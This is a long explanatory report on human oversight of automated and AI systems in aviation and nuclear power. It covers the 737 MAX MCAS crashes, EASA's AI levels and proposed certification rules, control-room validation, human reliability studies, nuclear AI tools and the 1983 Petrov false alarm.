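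On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting this until handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and no alert identified it.

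A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. So the override could work, but the next crew didn't find it in time. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidance but proved incorrect.

After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the switches that cut off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

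### What the assumption was worth

The assumption about pilots also lowered the reliability required of MCAS. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which US guidance allows up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The guidance allows a "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Suppose MCAS failed as often as its class permitted, and that the aircraft was lost whenever the crew reacted too late. If q is the share of crews who react too late, the rate of losses per flight hour is

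10⁻⁵ × q

To keep this at or below 10⁻⁹, no more than one crew in 10,000 may react too late. By the 3/n rule for seeded errors, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 surprise simulator tests with no late reactions, more than anyone could run. Testing 59 crews with no late reactions would only show that at most one in 20 reacts too late, 500 times the limit.

The calculation shows how much a designer asks of pilots by counting on them to turn a catastrophic failure into a major one. It isn't an estimate of the crash rate, because the real fault may have been rarer than its class allowed. It is usually easier to make the machine less dependent on pilots. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and cannot push harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

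### The joint review of the 737 MAX

In April 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had approved the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They worked mainly from certification documents and briefings, and published their findings that October. The team did not investigate the two 737 MAX crashes or decide when the aircraft could fly again.

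The review found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across documents, and some of these were not updated as the design changed. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The review also found that nobody had adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions, evaluated the possible effects in the cockpit, or identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload.

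Their 12 recommendations included bringing human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) into the whole certification process and adding specialists in the field at the FAA. They also wanted the FAA to assess each function's effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew, instead of approving changes piece by piece.

The review came late. Other countries' authorities had largely relied on the FAA's original approval, so their agreement added little evidence that the aircraft was safe.

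In September 2020, regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the EU met at London's Gatwick Airport and evaluated the proposed training in a simulator with airline pilots of different experience levels. Unlike the joint AI exercises of 2024 and 2025, this joint test included the people who would have to use the override. But the pilots almost certainly knew what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX, and they were probably more alert to a trim fault than a crew on an ordinary flight. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training.

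The US Congress took up several of the review's themes in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which called for research on human factors in aircraft design and certification. In 2024, the FAA finished a rule on safety assessments that deals mainly with hidden failures and combinations of failures. These assessments still depend on realistic estimates of how crews respond.

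### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it takes over from a person. The table combines the levels from EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities with the sublevels from Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
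| 1A | Supports the person's grasp of the situation | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Supports the person's choice among options | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts automatically to help with the person's task | Oversees and can override |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal, and may act automatically | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with little supervision | Can still override |
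| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override |

The cockpit tool FOR-DEC AI would probably belong in Level 1B. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty, and that its maker insists the pilot remains the decision-maker. EASA's 2024 guidance describes a system that detects obstacles with laser sensors and cameras. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the crew monitors this system and can override or disconnect it at any time.

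The levels describe formal authority, which can differ from how much choice pilots actually have. TCAS only gives commands, so an AI that did the same job might look like Level 1B, but pilots would have seconds to respond and a duty to obey. MCAS resembled Level 2, because it acted by itself and the crew could disconnect it. Being able to override it "at any time" did not help crews who hadn't worked out what was happening, or who disconnected it too late.

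In a 2024 paper, EASA said it aimed to have Level 2 in use around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. The rules for the lower levels are expected sooner.

### What applicants have to show

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules for public comment in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and apply to aviation in general. A second proposal is meant to adapt them to particular fields such as maintenance and air traffic control. According to Ryan, as of 10 September 2026 EASA had not published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first, whose comment period closed in March.

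Under the first proposal, an organisation would have to assess the risks of an AI system before asking for approval, including hazards that ordinary software doesn't have. Halldale reports that it would also have to:

- define the system's operational domain, and show that its training and test data represent those conditions
- explain the system's outputs and limits well enough for operators to intervene safely
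- set measurable performance indicators, and keep records that investigators can trace
- train any new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change, since the system may not go on learning in service

EASA asks for a "clear and workable" human role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Alerting, override and recovery are separate demands, and the earlier accidents show how a system can meet one and fail another.

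| Demand | Überlingen | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting: the person learns of the problem in time and understands it | The controller's visual warning was off, and the Tupolev's crew got contradictory commands | Several alerts came at once, and none named MCAS |
| Override: the person can stop or overrule the system | The Tupolev's crew could fly against TCAS, and did | Two switches cut off the electric trim |
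| Recovery: the person can bring the operation back to safety | The controller could have corrected the instruction, but never realised that it conflicted with TCAS | The Ethiopian crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand |

An applicant could therefore demonstrate a working off switch and still leave the crew unable to save the aircraft. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". That is the right question after the 737 MAX, but the paper includes no way to measure this. An authority could ask how many crews recovered in the time available when surprised by the fault and all its alerts.

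The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further and told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It also warned against rules that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It worries that a system may stop responding at the edge of its operational domain, or produce a made-up answer without warning.

That danger is real, but the remedy is a poor fit for Überlingen. Aviation resolved the conflict there by taking a decision away from the crew and the controller, because neither could make it reliably in the time available. The pilots' argument is more convincing for decisions that people have minutes to think about, such as where to divert a flight with a sick passenger.

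### When nobody is watching

EASA (2026) opened its Concept Paper Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The paper explores Level 3 and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It is draft guidance and is not binding, but EASA's concept papers can affect certification before any rule exists. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) noted that certification projects were already applying the first two papers through special conditions, the requirements a regulator sets for an unusual design.

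*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned and unofficial essay on the opening chapters, describes two substitutes for a person who watches continuously. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" does what a watchful person would do.

A person overseeing an AI remotely depends on its alerts, so every fault the AI misses becomes an error of omission. An applicant would need to show how often the system fails without detecting the failure, which is harder to test than how quickly a person responds to an alert.

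Delegated oversight could react faster than a person, and boredom would never impair it. But the same fault can cause both the overseer and the system it monitors to fail. A second program that read the same faulty airflow sensor as MCAS would also have calculated that the nose was too high. Delegated oversight is also hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for oversight by natural persons, although mefby reports that EASA designed both arrangements to meet that article.

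The essay also describes a "net safety benefit". If an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, it could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This addresses the fair complaint that certification has traditionally given systems little credit for the accidents they prevent. But complacency among users could cancel part of the benefit.

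### When a checked tool needs no qualification

An AI that reads engine images stays in the workshop, so EASA treats it as a tool used by an approved organisation. EASA proposes a risk-based filter for such tools that includes the exemption for outputs that someone fully and independently verifies. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification (formal evidence that it can be trusted for its task) matched to the risk.

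The idea has precedent in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. An engineer verifying a software tool's output can often compare it with a written requirement, but the engine inspector has no such requirement and has to search an image for a crack.

"Independently" can also mean either that the inspector is organisationally separate or that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An inspector who works in a different department from the person running the AI is organisationally separate, but if they see the label "sound" before looking at the blade, their mistakes will probably correlate with the AI's.

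A loose reading of the rule would exempt the AI from qualification under the wrong arrangement at the engine base. If one inspector signs all 1,000 readings a day, the base could argue that a person verifies everything. But if the AI is wrong in 2% of readings, that inspector lets eight errors a day through. Under the redesigned job, nobody reads 800 of the images, so the base would clearly have to qualify the tool.

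That may be the right outcome for the second arrangement, since 800 blades depend on the AI alone. But the first also relies on the AI more than its paperwork suggests. EASA could address this by accepting a check as full verification only if the inspector judges each image before seeing the AI's answer and catches an agreed share of seeded errors. A base that couldn't meet those conditions would have to qualify its tool, even though someone signs every reading.

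### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act applies its high-risk requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, to aircraft makers indirectly, through aviation rules. Its Article 108 amended the basic aviation regulation so that these requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's proposal is meant to turn the requirements into specifications that aviation companies can follow.

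The 2026 Digital Omnibus added the same wording to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, extending the duty to areas such as flight operations, aerodromes and the training of air traffic controllers. Aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approval and enforcement.

A duty to take requirements into account allows more discretion than a duty to apply them exactly. That discretion can help in aviation, where a rule that simply guaranteed crews the power to override could lead to a repeat of the Tupolev crew's mistake. But it could also weaken an oversight requirement in the sector's rules, so the wording of the second proposal matters more to an airline than the wording of the Act.

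EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend. They include the rules on air operations, aircrew and controllers' licences, as well as those on continuing airworthiness, which govern maintenance organisations like the engine base.

### One pilot awake in cruise

EASA has directly investigated the assumption that one pilot can manage an airliner alone during cruise, the quietest part of the flight. Airliners on long routes carry extra pilots so that two can be at the controls while others sleep. Manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, with automation taking over some of the second pilot's work.

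A research consortium led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR studied for EASA whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. In its final results, published in 2025, the consortium concluded that this could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The problems included a lone pilot falling ill, falling asleep or needing the toilet, the loss of a colleague who cross-checks actions, and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking. EASA turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that could first make flights with two pilots safer.

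The proposal resembled the night shift in Zurich, where one controller worked while another rested, and it relied on the same assumption that a quiet period would stay quiet. A 2009 accident suggests how little time a resting pilot may have. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic while the captain was on a break. Two other pilots were at the controls throughout. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, but the crew never regained control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return.

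The result left the burden of proof with those who wanted to remove the second pilot, much as Green proposed for government algorithms, but it does not prove that one pilot can never be enough. Aviation professionals seem likely to approve of that caution. In a survey published by EASA (2025), they rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average. About two-thirds rejected at least one use, and participants worried that their skills would decline.

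### Testing the model: MLEAP

EASA's rules also need methods for testing the AI itself. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) for EASA, finishing in 2024. They examined ways to check whether data are complete and representative, whether a model *generalises* (performs well on cases it was not trained on), and whether it is *robust* (copes with small disturbances in its input).

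The project applied these methods to transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and a neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system for drones. The damage detector is similar to the engine base's AI. To meet all three criteria, the engine AI would need training images that cover the kinds of blades it will inspect, good results on blades that aren't in those images, and readings that don't change when the lamp is slightly dimmer.

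It is difficult to show that an operational domain has been completely covered. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's 2024 guidance calls for evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. One suggested approach is to divide the domain into small cells and check the data and the model's stability in each.

Suppose the engine base describes each image by six conditions, such as blade type, lighting and sharpness, and divides each condition into five ranges. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. To show with 95% confidence, for each cell separately, that the AI errs in no more than 5% of cases, the base would need at least 59 images per cell, or more than 920,000 in total, and the AI would have to make no errors on them. Two more such conditions would multiply the number of images by 25.

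Many cells would describe combinations that never occur, and the base could merge others where the AI behaves similarly. But someone has to justify those decisions, and a combination that everyone assumed would never occur can go untested. The 737 MAX tests had this kind of gap, because they covered the stabiliser's movement without the alerts that came with it.

MLEAP's three topics all concern the model and its data, so its methods can't show how a startled crew would respond to a wrong output.

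### A shared standard, and the American approach

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, are writing a common standard that describes how to develop and approve aviation products containing machine learning. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists their joint group, WG-114/G-34, among the contributors to EASA's work. The group was still drafting the standard in 2025 and planned to start with models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service.

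A common standard would spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence and let regulators compare systems on the same basis. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal. Their expertise is useful, but a mistaken assumption about pilots in the shared documents could mislead authorities on both sides of the Atlantic. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions matched industry guidance, which shows that this can happen.

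The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards where it can. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. This is close to EASA's proposal, which doesn't allow AI to learn in service.

EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" at Level 2, while the FAA, in its roadmap, advises against personifying AI and wants responsibility to stay with people. This difference could affect design. A crew that thinks of the AI as a colleague may expect it to speak up when something is wrong, as the Tupolev's copilot did, but an AI that has left its operational domain may not detect that anything is wrong.

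## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons: verification, simulators and launch decisions

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser fault without the alerts that would accompany it. The nuclear industry tests its control rooms more thoroughly. Before a new control room design goes into service in the United States, real operators must handle faults, alarms and the plant's response at the same time. The industry adopted this practice after an accident in which confusing instruments misled operators.

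### After Three Mile Island

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A lamp on the control panel went out when the automatic controls signaled the relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the NRC's special inquiry, examined the control room as well as the operators.

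The NRC then required plant owners to review their control rooms, including the layout, alarms, control labels and lighting. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, the aim was to give operators better information so they could prevent accidents or cope with them. Plants also had to install a console that shows the most important safety measurements in one place.

Training simulators improved more slowly. A 1981 standard called for simulators to closely match a "reference plant", but as the NRC points out, this did not have to be the plant where the trainees worked. Operators could therefore train on an accurate copy of a different plant's control room.

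### Testing the crew and the control room together

The NRC later extended its reviews to the whole process of designing a control room. Its guide for these reviews, NUREG-0711, includes a final test called *integrated system validation*. O'Hara (2021), in *Integrated System Validation*, defines this as an evaluation that uses performance-based tests to find out whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation. The test runs roughly as follows:

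1. The testers set up a simulator that reproduces the main control room in full, including its displays, alarms and procedures, and that responds as fast as the real plant would.
2. They recruit crews who resemble the plant's future operators. The guide excludes people who helped design the control room, and warns against picking only the best crews.
3. They choose scenarios that cover normal operation, failed instruments and accidents, as well as conditions that make work harder, such as a heavy workload. They may not choose only scenarios that are likely to end well.
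4. They set acceptance criteria before the test, such as isolating a leak within 20 minutes.
5. They run the scenarios. If a crew fails a pass-or-fail criterion, the designers have to find the cause and resolve it before the NRC accepts the design.

The testers also measure the crew's workload and how well the crew understands what the plant is doing. These measurements can reveal problems that the outcome alone would not. For example, a crew may stop a leak in time while believing it is somewhere else.

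Many details of a validation test have to be settled beforehand. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, Reed's *AP1000 Human Factors Engineering Integrated System Validation Plan* assigns crews to scenarios, describes how to measure their awareness of the situation, and sets criteria for repeating a test. Without such criteria, a company could change a display after a failure and repeat only the scenario it expects to go better.

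Validation can't show that crews almost never fail. If eight crews all succeed in a scenario, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%. It is much better at exposing design faults, because a misleading display may confuse several of the eight crews. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the conditions for drawing a wider conclusion. The simulator must represent the plant, the measurements must capture the performance that matters, the test design must not favour a result, and the data must support the statistics.

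An engine maintenance base could use this whole procedure to test its AI. The test would need inspectors who had no part in choosing the software, a realistic queue of images, interruptions such as phone calls, and a pass mark set in advance.

### Predicting what crews would do at Halden

Nobody can test crews on every possible accident, so safety engineers also estimate how likely people are to fail at a given task, a practice called *human reliability analysis* (HRA). Plants had used several HRA methods for years with little evidence of how well any of them predicted crews' performance. The International HRA Empirical Study tested these methods at the Halden simulator in Norway between 2007 and 2011.

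Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with a broken tube in a steam generator, where hot reactor water heats a separate supply of water to make steam. The break lets radioactive water leak into the steam side. Each crew faced a simple version and a complex one, in which a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation alarms gave no warning of the leak. In a second set of scenarios, the steam generators lost their water supply.

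About a dozen teams of analysts from regulators, power companies and research institutes received the same description of the scenarios and the control room. Each team used its method to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each task, and why. The teams submitted their predictions without seeing how the crews had done, and a separate group compared the predictions with the crews' actual performance.

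| Task in the tube-rupture scenarios | Crews that failed to do it in time |
|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking generator within 20 minutes, simple version | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate it within 25 minutes, complex version | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, with an indicator showing it open | 0 of 7 |
| The same, with an indicator wrongly showing it closed | 7 of 7 |

The last two rows show the same problem as the lamp at Three Mile Island. Every crew with a correct indicator succeeded, but the crews with a false one did not succeed within five minutes, despite thirty years of better training.

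The analysts' failure probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a hundred or more. Suppose an accident happens once in 100 years and leads to core damage only if the crew fails. If one team puts the chance of failure at one in ten and another at one in 1,000, the first predicts core damage once in 1,000 years and the second once in 100,000. A regulator might close the plant based on the first estimate but ignore the problem based on the second.

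Teams did better at separating hard tasks from easy ones, though some underrated the hardest. They often named reasonable causes of difficulty, such as stress or poor displays, but had more trouble describing how a crew would come to misunderstand the situation. Crews also differed in how they shared information and how strictly they followed procedures, and a single probability for "the crew" leaves out these differences.

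With 14 crews, the study could check predictions with any precision only for hard tasks. Seven failures among 14 crews give a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 77% for the failure rate. A task that no crew failed could have a true failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in ten.

The design also gave most methods only one team, so an odd prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. A follow-up at an American plant's training simulator therefore gave each method to more than one team and let the analysts visit the plant. Teams using the same method still disagreed considerably. If five laboratories each test an engine AI with a different scoring method, they will have the same trouble explaining why their results differ, so at least two laboratories should use each method.

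Organisers of joint tests could also adopt the sealed predictions. A software maker who says that inspectors will catch nine out of ten wrong readings should write that down before the test, along with the kinds of crack they will miss. The maker then can't easily explain away a failed prediction.

### Four regions of nuclear AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators sort uses of AI by how much the system does without people and by how serious a failure could be. The maintenance and control examples in the table come from their paper, and the document search example probably fits their categories.

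| | AI informs or recommends | AI acts, supervised or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: searching old documents | Region 2: making routine operating decisions |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: controlling or protecting the reactor |

In region 3, a person has time to check an output before anyone acts on it, but a missed error could be serious. The regulators therefore want a robust way to verify every output. In region 4, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. The AI must work properly, or something more reliable must limit the damage when it doesn't. Requiring a person's signature in region 4 would either delay the action or lead people to sign without checking.

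A system can also be more dangerous than its region suggests. The regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which is not itself a safety system. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown could force the reactor's protection system to act. The person approving the maintenance plan would have to think several steps ahead to notice this risk.

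The regulators also describe how AI could weaken operators' ability to check their instruments. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and compare one gauge with another to spot a fault. They have learned to trust their panels because the instruments are predictable. If an AI gives no reasons for its outputs, operators cannot check it in either of these ways, and they may distrust it entirely or become complacent.

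### Limits around the AI

The regulators wrote in 2024, "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Nuclear safety cases normally rely on failure probabilities for pumps and valves. The regulators added that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

One solution is to rely on a conventional system to restrict what the AI sees and what it can do, so that even a bad output stays within safe limits. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and several independent layers of defence so that safety never depends on a single layer.

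Suppose a conventional limiter fails to block an unsafe command once in 10,000 attempts. If the AI sends one unsafe command a week, one gets through about every 190 years, but at one an hour, one gets through almost every year. Operators therefore need an upper limit on how often the AI sends unsafe commands, but not its exact failure probability. They could count these commands and shut the AI off if they become more frequent.

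The limits also have to cover a series of outputs. Boeing's MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 2.5 degrees at a time, but it could do so repeatedly. Where a command is safe at one power level and dangerous at another, the limiter needs to measure the power level independently rather than rely on the value the AI reports.

If one of the three regulators accepts an AI system, the others do not have to accept a similar use and may carry out their own assessments. Repeating the assessment is expensive, but it can catch the first regulator's mistakes. The three regulators plan to harmonise their approaches as far as practicable.

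Later work has been narrower. The NRC's AI page, last reviewed in November 2026, now refers to AI as "super intelligence". It describes a joint project with French and German organisations on software that analyses written text. The American part deals with reports of events at nuclear plants. The page also cites an October 2024 assessment of NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The assessment found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI but identified areas that may need clarification. The page mentions no new method for calculating an AI component's failure probability.

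The NRC finalised a rule on 22 October 2026 that lets companies that want to build commercial reactors use analyses and test data from demonstrations for the Energy Department and the Department of War, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. For an AI, such data would be most useful if the demonstration had the same operational domain and kind of crew as the commercial reactor.

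### A document assistant for the American fleet

Most AI in American nuclear plants today is used for work with documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's finding that the operators of nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. The language models in these tools provide their output to people and are not used in plant operations.

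The company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) across the US nuclear fleet in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA answers questions using regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and searches records of past events by meaning instead of exact words.

The Three Mile Island accident shows why such a search could matter. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut off emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

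Atomic Canyon's main safeguard is citation. NEI Magazine reports that each answer links to the records behind it so that plant staff can check it. The industry also supervised the project. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as sponsor, the Electric Power Research Institute as project manager, and a committee that includes several power companies. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that industry groups helped develop and validate NIVA.

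Citations help engineers catch invented claims, but not omissions. If the 1977 event were missing from an answer about stuck valves, every citation in that answer could still be correct.

Austin's slides from a March 2026 symposium mark all their screenshots of NIVA as unverified output and give no accuracy figures. Field tests at the Diablo Canyon plant in California can't prove that the underlying AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous invented answers, though NEI Magazine says they did. If engineers checked 300 answers and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten a day if the fleet's staff ask 1,000 questions daily.

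A plant could measure the more important kind of error directly. It could ask NIVA about past events that the plant's experts know well and count how many the system finds. It could then remove a crucial record from a test copy of the archive and see whether the engineer who reads the answer notices the gap. ANS's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* describes plans for a shared set of tests for AI systems that search public nuclear documents. Plants could use the results to compare products, but someone other than Atomic Canyon should choose the questions. The tests would still not assess the engineer who reads the answers.

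The need for such tests will grow if NIVA starts to diagnose faults. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. NEI Magazine expects it to suggest which equipment may have failed and guide staff through complex problems step by step, with citations that engineers can check before they work on the equipment. Diagnosing faults in equipment that matters to safety would move NIVA from region 1 to region 3.

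### Adjusting a reactor from another state

Researchers have also let AI control a very small reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a test with Purdue University and the University of Illinois. The test linked computers in Idaho, Purdue's PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

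The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The system calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod and smoothed out small changes in power. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand during these adjustments. The reactor's own safety controls always took priority, much as the three regulators recommend.

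The Energy Department says its wider programme for AI in nuclear energy has "human-in-the-loop workflows". That phrase doesn't usually cover a control loop that moves the rod without waiting for approval. People could at most supervise the loop and intervene, and the conventional safety system was the main safeguard.

The test shows that the remote connection and the control method can work, but a power station is a much harder setting. PUR-1 has a maximum thermal power of 12 kilowatts, according to POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*. A large commercial reactor produces about 250,000 times as much heat. A validation in the style of NUREG-0711 would also have to test whether operators notice when the AI makes poor adjustments and can take over when the link to Idaho fails. Stein notes that the NRC, in its guide, already expects designers to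 justify each automated function and show that operators can take manual control if it fails.

### Automation bias in slow reviews

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Adam Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, applies research on automation bias to regulators who use AI to summarise applications, check them against the rules or flag anomalies. Reviewing an application can take months or years, so reviewers have far more time than pilots. Several people usually check the same application, and they have to give written reasons.

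Stein thinks these advantages can wear away without anyone noticing. Reviewers may start to treat the lack of an AI warning as evidence that an application has no problem. They may lose practice at reading long technical documents, and each may assume that a colleague has checked the AI's work. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Four reviewers who begin with the same AI summary are also likely to make correlated errors.

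Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion on any conclusion that matters to safety before seeing the AI's. Stein also recommends linking every finding to its evidence, doing some reviews without AI, naming the person responsible for each judgment, and inserting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Inserting errors may be the most useful of these measures, because trials in which people judge before seeing the AI's opinion have had mixed results.

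Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce because regulators have made little use of AI in reviews so far. Most of the evidence comes from decisions that took seconds or minutes. Habits may plausibly form over two years of reviews as they do over two hours in a simulator, but nobody has measured this. The NRC could start by recording how many inserted errors its staff catch without AI, before they come to depend on it.

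The agency may also have less time than Stein assumes. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That is still a long time for one document, but a reviewer with several applications and a deadline has a reason to accept the AI's summary.

### Should AI write the safety case?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the way promoters propose to use AI in nuclear licensing. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that they oversimplify licensing by treating it as a matter of producing documents faster. Engineers find weaknesses in a design while they build the safety argument and defend it against the regulator's questions. If a language model writes the argument, the applicant may produce all the required documents but understand the plant less well. A fluent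 draft can also contain subtle errors that reviewers miss.

Guerra and Khlaaf also see a political cause. AI companies want nuclear plants to power their data centres, so the industry that sells the licensing tools also gains from faster licences. They also warn about the spread of sensitive nuclear information, since developers need nuclear data to train and run their models.

Companies and officials have argued for AI on other grounds, though not in direct reply. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the industry has too few engineers to expand as planned without generative AI. Lauderdale expects the tools to help workers do more and never replace them. The NRC says its project on event reports will keep expert judgment "firmly in the loop", and it considers its existing rules largely adequate.

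The shortage of engineers is a good reason to save their time, but it also leaves fewer people to check the AI. Assurances that a human will stay in the loop don't address Guerra and Khlaaf's main point, because an expert can approve every page of a safety case without having done the thinking that would have revealed a flaw.

The dispute looks easier to settle for some tasks than for others. If an AI finds the right form or checks that cross-references match, little understanding is lost. If it explains why a cooling system will survive an earthquake, the engineers need to have worked that out themselves. The NRC could test whether they have by questioning the applicant's engineers without letting them consult the document or the AI. An applicant who can't defend an assumption would have to redo that part of the analysis.

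### Weapons and the false alarm of 1983

Military crews may have only seconds to question a machine's output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. The system had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats. Stein cites an analysis that attributes the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in these classifications, a trust that training had done too little to correct.

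People responding to a nuclear warning have slightly longer to act, but far more is at stake. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor.

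Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, though missiles would have taken several minutes to come within its range. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile engine flames.

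Petrov gave the warning a real review. He had an engineer's knowledge of the system, understood its limits and was willing to contradict it. He believed that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. But he later said that he had been far from certain, and one correct judgment under such conditions is little evidence of how often other officers would get it right.

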